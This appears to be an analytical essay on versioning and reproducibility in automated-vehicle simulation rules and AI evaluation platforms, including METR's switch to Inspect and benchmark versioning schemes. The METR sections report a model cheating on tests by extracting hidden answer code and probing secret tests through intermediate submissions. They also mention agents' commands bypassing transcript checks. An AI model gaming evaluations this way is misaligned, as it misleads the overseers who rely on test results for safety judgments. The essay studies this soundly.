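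Part 4 doesn't specify how long the manufacturer must keep a stored version, or in what form. A saved installer may be useless after ten years if the license server has shut down or the old graphics driver won't run on any available machine. A careful manufacturer would periodically start the stored copy and repeat a known test.

Clause 3.2.6.4 covers models that involve chance, such as simulated traffic in which other cars brake at random moments. The manufacturer must measure how much the models' results vary and be able to rerun the models deterministically. Part 4 defines a deterministic system as one that always produces the same output from the same inputs.

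Storing the seed may be enough for a traffic model. But Chance and colleagues found in CARLA that a simulator built on a game engine can also vary with the timing of its threads, which a seed doesn't control. Since the clause mentions only stochastic models, a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't apply to an engine that is meant to be deterministic but isn't. A separate clause on uncertainty still requires an estimate of how much the whole toolchain's results vary.

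One way to avoid unstable timing is to record everything the simulated sensors sent to the vehicle and play it back. This helps investigators find out why the vehicle acted as it did in an old test. It's less useful for testing new driving software, because a recorded pedestrian can't react to a vehicle that now brakes earlier. Part 4 calls a test with recorded surroundings *open-loop* and one in which the surroundings respond *closed-loop*.

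Clause 3.4.5.7.2 allows manufacturers to carry over documents and results from earlier credibility assessments. This saves them from repeating the brake tests, for example, when only the rain model has changed. But the clause sets no conditions, and a change to one model can affect another. For example, a new suspension model may make the vehicle dip further when it brakes, which tilts the radar and changes what it detects. The old results for the radar model would then describe a radar at a different angle. Another clause lets the manufacturer choose whether to validate single models, combinations or the whole system, so it might never test the new suspension model and the radar model together.

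Section 4 requires a *simulation handbook*, a document that follows the outline of Part 4 and gives the evidence for each topic. The manufacturer delivers the handbook with the toolchain release it describes and the data from that release. The manufacturer keeps the handbook up to date for as long as it uses the toolchain. The authority may audit the handbook or carry out physical tests.

The handbook resembles the configuration record for the simulated office, but it also has to justify the modeling assumptions and show that the people who run the simulations are competent. Part 4 is unclear about who judges that competence. It says the authority "may not substitute its judgment" with the manufacturer's. Read literally, this means the authority has to judge for itself, but the drafters may have meant that it shouldn't overrule the manufacturer.

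### No set size of change

Unlike the reactor rule, which sets a threshold of 50 °F, Part 4 doesn't state how large a change must be before the manufacturer has to validate the toolchain again.

Automated driving approval calls for numerical thresholds. The manufacturer chooses what to measure, such as the vehicle's speed or the time left before a collision, decides how closely simulation and reality must agree, and justifies that tolerance. These thresholds compare the toolchain with the real world rather than with its previous release, so a new release can shift many results without failing any test.

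The European Commission says it kept the framework general because driving systems and simulations differ widely. A limit in meters might suit a radar model but would mean nothing for a model of rain on a camera lens. This is a good argument against a single numerical limit for all manufacturers, but it doesn't explain why Part 4 lets them set no numerical limit at all. Part 4 could have required each manufacturer to name its own triggers in advance, as the FDA's predetermined change control plans do for medical devices.

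The manufacturer gives the vehicle software that matters for approval an identification number, which represents the approved version. Part 4 creates no such number for the toolchain, but the manufacturer must record the toolchain's version.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change Part 4. Most of the amendment concerns automated parking, which the EU wants to allow in unlimited numbers instead of at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. The operating manual for a parking system must now include a process for assessing planned changes to the place where it operates, such as moving a ramp in a garage. Part 4 still has no matching requirement to assess changes to a simulated garage.

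The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes guidance on applying the regulation. Its first interpretation document, from early 2024, includes an appendix on assessing toolchain credibility. JRC (2025) describes two later additions. The first covers safety management and remote management, and the second covers the authority's own tests and the vehicle's operating conditions. Guidance can advise a manufacturer to revalidate after certain kinds of change, but it can't create a legal duty that the regulation doesn't impose.

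### A radar model changes after approval

In a hypothetical example, a shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route. Its manufacturer bought a radar model from a supplier and used it in release 12 of the toolchain to produce approval data. In one scenario, the shuttle travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) through heavy snow toward a person standing in its lane. The cameras are of little use, so the result depends on the distance at which the radar detects the person.

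The shuttle takes half a second to react and can brake at only 3 m/s² on the slippery road. The distance it needs to stop is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 39 m

On a snowy test track, the real radar detected a dummy at 36 m, while the supplier's model gave 40 m. The model passed because the 4 m difference was within the manufacturer's tolerance of 5 m. In release 12, the shuttle stopped with about a meter to spare.

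After the approval, the supplier corrects how the model simulates snow weakening the radar signal. The new model gives 34 m, which is also within the tolerance and closer to the track result. In release 13, the shuttle hits the person at about 20 km/h. With the real radar's 36 m, the impact speed would have been about 16 km/h. The approved result was wrong, though both versions of the model had passed the manufacturer's validation.

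An authority that applied Part 4 strictly could have caught this before approving the shuttle. The manufacturer has to show that its tolerance is acceptable for the purpose of the test, and 5 m isn't acceptable when one meter can determine whether the shuttle stops in time or collides. The manufacturer also has to add safety margins that reflect the uncertainty of the results. Part 4 is less useful to the authority after the approval.

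| Question | What Part 4 provides | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Which radar model produced the approved result? | Release 12 in storage, with its data traceable to it | How long the stored release has to remain usable |
| What did the supplier change? | A description of the changes in release 13, and the manufacturer's reasons for trusting outside products | How much the supplier has to disclose |
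| Who accepted the new model? | A record of the manufacturer's internal review | What should make the reviewers refuse |
| Does the new model match reality? | A validation method and the manufacturer's 5 m tolerance | When carried-over results can replace a new comparison |
| Does the approved result still hold? | The means to run the scenario in both releases | Whether anybody has to do so |
| Will the authority find out? | A right to audit the handbook | Whether the manufacturer has to send in a release that it didn't use for approval data |

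The manufacturer's reviewers therefore make the first decision, and they may reasonably treat the update as an improvement. The authority can intervene if it audits the handbook at the right time. Part 4 lets the assessor decide whether some models and tools need a full credibility assessment. A radar model that determines whether a vehicle detects a pedestrian should get one, because the assessor has to consider the danger to people and how strongly the simulation influences the vehicle's design.

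The supplier's duties are also uncertain. The March 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to arrange for safety management to cover outside organizations that help develop their driving systems. This clearly includes the company that builds the radar, but a company that sells only a simulated radar might argue that it isn't covered.

The authority could also learn of the update through an amendment to the approval documents. The application for approval describes the methods and tools the manufacturer used for validation, and the EU's general type-approval law has its own procedure for amending approval documents. Whether a new radar model makes the description out of date depends on how detailed it is.

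Experience on the road might also expose the error. If the shuttle hits somebody who then needs medical attention, the manufacturer has to notify the authorities without delay. It also has to show in a yearly report that the vehicles perform consistently with the safety assessment made before they went on sale. Like the yearly flight simulator tests, this report is due even if nobody has changed anything. But the report can reveal the fault in the radar model only after a shuttle has encountered a pedestrian in heavy snow.

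The manufacturer could find the fault sooner by running the approval scenarios on releases 12 and 13 in a bridging study. The stored release makes this possible, but reusing the old seeds may not keep the other simulated conditions the same. If all the models draw random numbers from one generator, a new radar model that draws one extra number per step will also change the traffic and the snowfall. Giving each model its own generator avoids this problem.

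### The United Nations texts of 2026

Two UN texts would extend similar duties beyond the EU. On June 24, 2026, the EU and countries including China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States established UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations, describes a consensus vote with three abstentions.

The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country in the underlying agreement is expected to start putting some or all of the text into national law. A country that concludes it can't do so must explain why in writing.

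The companion text, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to an older agreement under which countries recognize each other's approvals. Delegates voted for it in the same week, but it was still legally a draft in October 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), it becomes law for the agreement's parties unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of July 30, 2026. A party can also opt out of applying it.

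According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative told delegates in March that both texts rely more on safety management, monitoring and a *safety case* (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) than on strict tests with pass and fail limits. The rules on simulation reflect the same preference. London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* reports that the draft global regulation required manufacturers to document their toolchains' assumptions, limitations, numerical errors and sources of uncertainty, and to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. The draft required quality in proportion to risk but set no level of accuracy.

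London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and would benefit if simulation became compulsory. The article's title was premature, since the vote hadn't yet taken place and the legal requirement depends on national law. But its account of the missing accuracy level is believable, because a vendor would have little reason to understate the demands on simulators.

A late amendment to the global regulation concerns versions indirectly. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it adds paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. GlobalAutoRegs includes this paragraph in its summary dated June 10 but not in its summary of the amendments proposed on May 15.

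Between those dates, experts at a drafting session noticed that the text lacked a change they had already agreed on. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the paper proposing that change as a submission from OICA, the international association of carmakers, to clarify which simulation-validation data manufacturers must retain. The experts then revised the drafts, and the new paragraph may have come from that correction.

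A written scope can trigger revalidation without a numerical threshold, because it shows when a new use, such as a different route, goes beyond the existing evidence.

The scope may also limit what an authority can check. The Commission has proposed an explanation of the tests that confirm a manufacturer's results, and it expects virtual tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Another proposal, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would let an assessor vary the starting conditions and other parameters if the toolchain can handle the variations. A manufacturer worried about difficult questions would therefore have a reason to define the scope narrowly, but its own simulated evidence would then support fewer claims.

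The published summary of late amendments to Regulation No. 185 mentions no matching paragraph. However, Canada's representative said the aim was to have the same technical requirements under both agreements, so the UN regulation may cover the matter elsewhere. Lawyers who apply both will need to compare the wording. A separate UN regulation on driver assistance systems, in which a person remains responsible for driving, has its own annex on toolchain credibility, according to the United Nations.

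A guidance document will accompany the two new texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a table that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. In September 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles forwarded a revised draft for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

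The guidance covers simulation credibility but introduces no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Delegates who want a binding trigger for revalidation will have to amend the regulations. They will be able to do so in the next phase, for which GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments are planned.

### Checking each release automatically

A manufacturer that releases a new toolchain every few weeks can't easily repeat the whole validation by hand, but it could automate much of the work. For each release, a server would run the validation scenarios, compare the results with stored test-track recordings and add those results to the handbook. If a result fell outside its tolerance, the server would block the release until an engineer had looked at the result.

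This check alone would pass release 13 of the shuttle's toolchain, because 34 m is within 5 m of the track result. The server should therefore also compare each release with the release used for the approval, which would show that the detection distance had shifted by 6 m and that a stop had become a collision. Part 4 requires the manufacturer to store a copy of release 12, which can serve as the baseline.

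The industry projects London describes are working on the measurements such a check would need. A group at ASAM, a standards body, is developing common metrics for simulation quality, which the field has lacked. In Britain, the Sim4CamSens project studies simulated camera sensors and has examined the draft UN regulation to decide what to work on. For each element of its simulator, rFpro documents the tests, the range of conditions in which the results hold, and the known limitations. A manufacturer can use this documentation in its handbook, but it is not an automatic test of every release.

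London explains that simulators are difficult to compare because their accuracy depends on how users configure and render the simulation. A supplier's validation report may therefore provide little evidence of accuracy for a customer that uses different settings. The customer has to rerun the supplier's tests in its own toolchain and record the settings with the results.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the server compares 200 measurements after each release, and each has a 1 percent chance of crossing its threshold through random variation alone. If the measurements are independent, there's an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm per release. Engineers will soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the server reruns each flagged measurement with new seeds and reports only those flagged twice, the chance falls to about 2 percent, but the server will also miss more of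 the small changes that are real.

A server can check every release against the 5 m tolerance, but a person who knows the shuttle's braking distance still has to decide whether that tolerance is acceptable.

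## METR's change of evaluation platform in January 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, switched evaluation platforms in January 2026. No regulation required it to compare the old and new platforms, but it did so in a bridging study and published the figures, so outsiders can check how much the switch changed its results.

### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR (2026) has tried to correct the common misreading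 that a model with a two-hour horizon can work alone for two hours.

The model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

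The system under test is the language model. The platform includes the tasks, the human times, the scoring rules, the curve fitting and the harness. The harness includes the *scaffold*, which is the prompts and program that let the model work through a task step by step.

### Two changes in one release

METR's January 2026 release, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, which increased the set from 170 to 228. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new set, were unchanged. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 had measured human completion times, and the other times are estimates.

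Most of the edits and removals dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR also revised the human completion time for 26 tasks. This can change a model's time horizon even if every run is identical, because METR measures the horizon in human time.

In the same release, METR replaced Vivaria, the test software it had written in 2023, with UK AISI's Inspect. The combined effect on some models' horizons was large. The table shows horizons for OpenAI (GPT and o3) and Anthropic (Claude) models, and how long the best models' horizon took to double.

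| Measure | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% |

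The horizon estimates for the oldest models in the table fell and those for the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises growth over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. Part of the difference may arise because METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models.

### Five models on both platforms

To isolate the effect of the software, METR ran five models on the old tasks under both Vivaria and Inspect, and three of them on the new tasks under both. The table gives the horizons in minutes.

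| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | Change | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | – | – |

METR then ran a paired t-test for each of the five models to check whether the average difference between the model's scores on the same tasks under the two platforms was larger than chance would explain. Pairing the scores prevents the large differences between easy and hard tasks from obscuring the effect of the software.

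GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria than under Inspect. If the software had no effect, two or more of five independent tests would be significant at the 5 percent level about 2 percent of the time. METR suggests that the two models were sensitive to the scaffold and performed slightly better with Vivaria's. The move to Inspect therefore changed both the scaffold and the underlying software, and the study can't separate their effects.

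METR also compared the platforms task by task. The models' average score was higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and under Inspect on 31. If neither platform had an advantage and the tasks were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. Tested individually, only three tasks showed a significant difference, but each test used at most five models, so it could detect only large effects.

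### How much of the change came from Inspect?

METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the software. Some of its figures support this. On the new tasks, the horizons of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by less than 3 percent between Vivaria and Inspect. METR also ran a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks under Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model. That appears to be the version in the table. If so, the move to Inspect did not contribute to the 35 percent fall in GPT-4's estimated horizon.

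The claim is weaker for GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from 9.2 minutes with the old tasks and software to about 5 with the new ones. If the software is changed first, the horizon falls to 6.0 minutes, so the software accounts for about 70 percent of the total fall, measured by ratios. If the tasks are changed first, the horizon falls to 6 minutes, and the software accounts for only about 30 percent. These shares are rough because the published figures are rounded.

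The order also matters for o3. Switching to Inspect lowered o3's time horizon by 17 percent on the old tasks and raised it by 3 percent on the new ones. The scaffold may have mattered more on tasks that METR later edited or removed, or the difference may be due to chance. A bridging study that used only one set of tasks would have missed the difference.

The models whose horizons changed most, GPT-5 and the November 2023 GPT-4, weren't among the five, so there is no direct measurement of Inspect's effect on them. Inspect may also have affected the trend. On the old tasks, the horizon doubled 5.0 times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 under Vivaria and 5.5 times under Inspect, which makes the doubling time about 9 percent shorter. The whole release shortened the doubling time since 2024 by 19 percent. METR's study doesn't rule out that the change of software caused about half of this, but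 two models are too few to show that it did.

Weaker models' horizons may also be less stable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly rises as the time people need for a task goes from two minutes to 30. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can change its horizon a lot. The horizons of GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-4 fall there, so their large percentage changes may reflect only small differences in performance.

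### Why overlapping intervals don't show equivalence

METR notes that the new horizons generally fall within the old confidence intervals. It calculates those intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data and recalculating the horizon for each sample. These intervals mainly show how much the horizon might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks.

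In the bridging study, both platforms used the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both horizons. METR acknowledges that the intervals overstate the variation between runs. Under Vivaria, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 104 to 1,285 minutes. If Inspect had halved the model's horizon to about 145 minutes, the result would still have fallen within that interval. The new doubling time of 131 days also falls within the old interval, which starts at 129 days.

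METR's data would allow a better comparison. In each bootstrap round, an analyst would draw one sample of tasks, calculate a model's horizon on that sample under both platforms, and record the ratio of the two horizons. The spread of the ratios would show how precisely the study measured the effect of changing platforms.

The paired t-tests use the same tasks on both platforms, but, as with the simulated diabetes patients, a lack of significance doesn't show equivalence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34 percent with no significant difference in its scores, while o3's horizon fell by 17 percent with a significant difference. This can happen because the test averages over all tasks, while the horizon also depends on which tasks the model completes. A few extra successes on long tasks can raise the horizon considerably but barely change the average score.

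To show equivalence, METR would have needed an interval for the difference that lay entirely inside an equivalence margin, and its post doesn't mention a margin. One way to choose a margin is to convert changes in horizon into days of progress. At the new doubling time, GPT-4o's 35 percent fall equals about 80 days. That would matter to someone forecasting next year's models, but probably not to someone checking whether a model can do a week's work.

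### Models that METR could not run again

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had time-horizon estimates under version 1.0. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Others were far from the best models available when they were released, so they were unlikely to affect the trend.

EU vehicle manufacturers have to store the toolchain, but a stored copy of Vivaria wouldn't have helped METR once a provider had withdrawn a model. METR ran two models, the March 2023 GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview, on the new tasks under Vivaria before they became unavailable. A bridging study can therefore test an old model only until its provider retires it.

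METR's trend since 2019 combines results from three configurations. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 keep their values from the old tasks and the old software. The two models that METR ran just in time have results from the new tasks and the old software, and the remaining models ran on the new versions of both. The doubling time over the whole period is 196 days for version 1.0 and 197 for this combined series. This agreement is limited evidence that the versions give consistent results, because the three oldest models have the same values in both calculations and strongly influence the slope of a line that starts in 2019.

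METR can't use a single factor to convert the old time horizons to the new platform, Inspect. On the old tasks, switching to Inspect lowered the horizons of three models and raised those of two.

### A correction without a new version number

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis code, which changed many of the horizons again even though no models had been rerun (METR, 2026). The code fits h and β to make a model's successes and failures as likely as possible, but it had also applied a penalty that grew with β, which favored curves that were too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve generally gives a longer 50% horizon, because the set has too few very long tasks to show how quickly success falls off. Making the penalty negligible cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones.

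METR kept the label Time Horizon 1.1 after the correction, so two people could quote version 1.1 horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, one from before the correction and one from after it, just as two researchers could report Ant-v2 scores from different physics engines. METR keeps a dated list of changes on its results page, so a reader who knows when someone copied a figure can tell which code produced it. Commit hashes for the analysis code and the table of human times would be more exact.

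Other choices in the analysis also affect the result. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50 percent sooner. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the set, gave the same model a horizon of just over seven hours.

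This sensitivity is greatest for the strongest models because they have solved most of the tasks. METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated in its February progress report, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

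The growth rate seems more robust than the individual horizons, at least to errors in the human task times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog post from November 2026, varied how the analysis handles uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, all the horizons double and the growth rate stays the same. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals tended to do the harder tasks, a possibility the post mentions but does not test.

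### One set of runs, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard ReAct scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other runs, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would score its work.

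The horizon depends on how METR scores those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and runs are the same. By comparison, the largest effect of Inspect in the bridging study was 35 percent. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

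Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

METR also has to find the cheating before it can apply any scoring rule. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, METR's staff look for others, and several people then review the flagged runs. A better detector would lower a model's horizon under the usual rule, even if the model behaved as before. The configuration record for such a test therefore needs to include the detector's model and instructions, the reviewers' guidelines and the scoring rule. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks also influence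 how often a model cheats, so a change of harness could also affect the horizon by changing how often the model cheats.

### From a capability to a safety judgment

A time horizon measures what a model can do, and evaluators use it to argue that a model isn't yet capable enough to cause a certain kind of harm. The unsafe rate in the simulated office, by contrast, directly measures how safely a model behaves.

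METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step beyond earlier models with respect to automating AI research or copying itself and operating outside human control. It based this partly on the model's time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, which it described as on trend. That comparison is fair only if the model's horizon and the trend come from the same version of the test. The same horizon might look unusually long against a trend in which horizons double every 165 days but ordinary against one in which they double every 131 days.

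METR couldn't rely on its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. This approach is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the conclusion then depends partly on the platforms that produced OpenAI's scores, so outsiders need configuration records for those platforms as well.

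METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest results. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. People's standards can shift from year to year, and a hash can't record them. To compare next year's designs with these, METR will need to keep some of the current ones and have the later graders score them again.

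## Software agent tests: what pinning covers and what it misses

METR replaced its test software once in about three years. The task collections that other evaluators download change far more often, because their maintainers keep correcting tasks, rewriting scoring code and adjusting time limits. A task's version number can show these edits, but not which machine ran the task or which harness connected the model to it.

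### How an agent test runs

Terminal-Bench is a collection of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Epoch AI, a research institute, describes each task as a folder with an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. The harness starts a container from the task's image and sends the model the instruction. It runs each command from the model in the container and returns the output, until the model marks the task finished or the run reaches a limit on time, turns or tokens. The test script then checks the container, for instance by running a program the agent had to compile.

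The image digest identifies the files in the container when it starts. It doesn't cover how much memory the container may use, whether it can reach the internet, or what the harness does when a conversation grows too long for the model, all of which the evaluator sets outside the image. Each Terminal-Bench score is for a model paired with an agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, because the program can change how well the model does.

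A task can also be impossible by mistake. In a test of dangerous skills, every model fails such a task and therefore looks safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* therefore requires developers to show that a model or a person can complete at least one sample of the test. This is a weak check, since the other samples may still be broken.

Agents' test scores vary randomly even when the settings are identical. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs by three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single-run scores for the same agent would differ by more than 4 points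 about one time in 20.

### What a new task number means

Inspect Evals is a public collection of more than 200 tasks for UK AISI's Inspect harness. According to a funding proposal on Manifund, a team at Arcadia Impact runs the collection, and its users include UK AISI, METR and the US government's AI testing center.

Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, every task has a version such as 3-D. Maintainers raise the number when a change "breaks fair evaluation comparisons" between the old and new versions. Such changes include a new prompt, a different dataset, changed scoring logic or a bug fix that affects results. Maintainers advance the letter when a change could break users' commands, such as renaming the option "max_toks" to "max_tokens". A corrected answer key would turn 3-D into 4-D, and the renamed option would turn it into 3-E.

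Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* advises contributors to raise a task's version if a change "could affect eval results or the task interface". This rule is suitably cautious, but it sets no minimum effect and requires no measurement, so the step from version 3 to 4 may mean one reworded sentence or an entirely new dataset. Only the changelog or a bridging study can show which. Related tasks also share a changelog and have their versions raised together, so a task's version can rise when nobody has changed that task.

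Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns, "When N changes between two evaluation runs, their results may not be directly comparable." N is the number before the hyphen in the task version. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* says, "When two logs share the same task_version, their results are comparable." That is too strong, because two logs can share a task version and still come from different harness releases, or from containers with different amounts of memory. An evaluator who needs to match an old score can install the release that contained the old task, but that doesn't restore the old hardware.

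The collection as a whole has a separate three-part version number, which is easy to misread. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes a scorer fix as a "patch", the smallest kind of release. Programmers normally install patches without much thought, but a scorer fix may make new scores incomparable with old ones, so the evaluator has to check the task's own version number.

Inspect itself has yet another sequence of version numbers. UK AISI lists a fix that stops agents' commands from bypassing the transcript and the output checks, and another for a newer OpenAI software library that broke replies passing through the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent works). Such a fix can affect many tasks without changing any task's version number. If the transcript missed some commands before the first fix, a judge that reads transcripts may find more unsafe acts afterward,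 even if the agent behaves the same way.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, which runs mostly question-and-answer tests. The harness's *Task Configuration Reference* gives this rule: "Bump the version for any breaking change to the task config." Maintainers also document the change in the task's README file. Programmers usually call a change "breaking" if existing code stops working. Correcting an answer key can change scores without breaking any code, so two careful maintainers could apply the rule differently. The rule also gives no guidance on comparing old scores with new ones, and it doesn't cover changes to the harness itself. For example, the harness's *Migration Guide* describes a new scoring pipeline in version 0.5. The new pipeline may not have changed any scores, but anyone comparing results across the upgrade has to check.

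Terminal-Bench adopted a more useful scheme with version 4.0. Each part of its three-part number tells users what to do with old results.

| Part that rises | Typical changes | Old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, corrected prompts, different tools or resource limits | Run the agent again |
| Second | A corrected test script, a closed loophole, a retuned model judge | Score the stored runs again |
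| Third | Documentation, pinning a dependency that used to move | Keep them |

Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resource limits, so the maintainers raised the first part and called for new runs.

Rescoring stored runs takes much less compute than repeating them, but the stored data must include everything the scorer reads. A test script that inspects files, for example, needs the container's final state, which a transcript may not contain. Rescoring also works only if the agent learned nothing from the scorer during the run. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests, so it might have acted differently with a corrected scorer.

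Keeping old results after someone pins a dependency is riskier than the table suggests. If the dependency's version could change before it was pinned, last year's runs and last month's may have used different versions under the same task number. Pinning prevents further changes but doesn't remove that earlier difference from the results.

### Memory limits and coding scores

Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and that errors in its computing cluster were causing up to 6 percent of tasks to fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to the way the cluster enforced each task's recommended memory and processor allocation.

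Container software has two settings for memory, an amount it guarantees and a ceiling at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. If the recommendation for a task was 4 GB, the software would kill a container that briefly needed 4.1 GB, even if the agent was about to finish. The leaderboard's provider allowed containers to exceed the recommendation temporarily.

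Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict one (1x) to no ceiling, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The table shows the three settings that Anthropic describes in most detail. The 2-point figure comes from subtracting the rise above 3x from the total rise.

| Ceiling | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
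| Recommended amount (1x) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount (3x) | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors fell significantly between 1x and 3x (p < 0.001), but the success rate barely changed because most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway. Above 3x, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so runs that no longer crashed can account for less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using approaches that the lower limit had ruled out, such as installing large packages or running memory-intensive tests.

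One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual data-science packages, which uses up a small container's resources before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed in both the small container and a larger one. A tight resource limit therefore favors agents that use fewer resources, and the choice of limit could change which of two AI models ranks higher.

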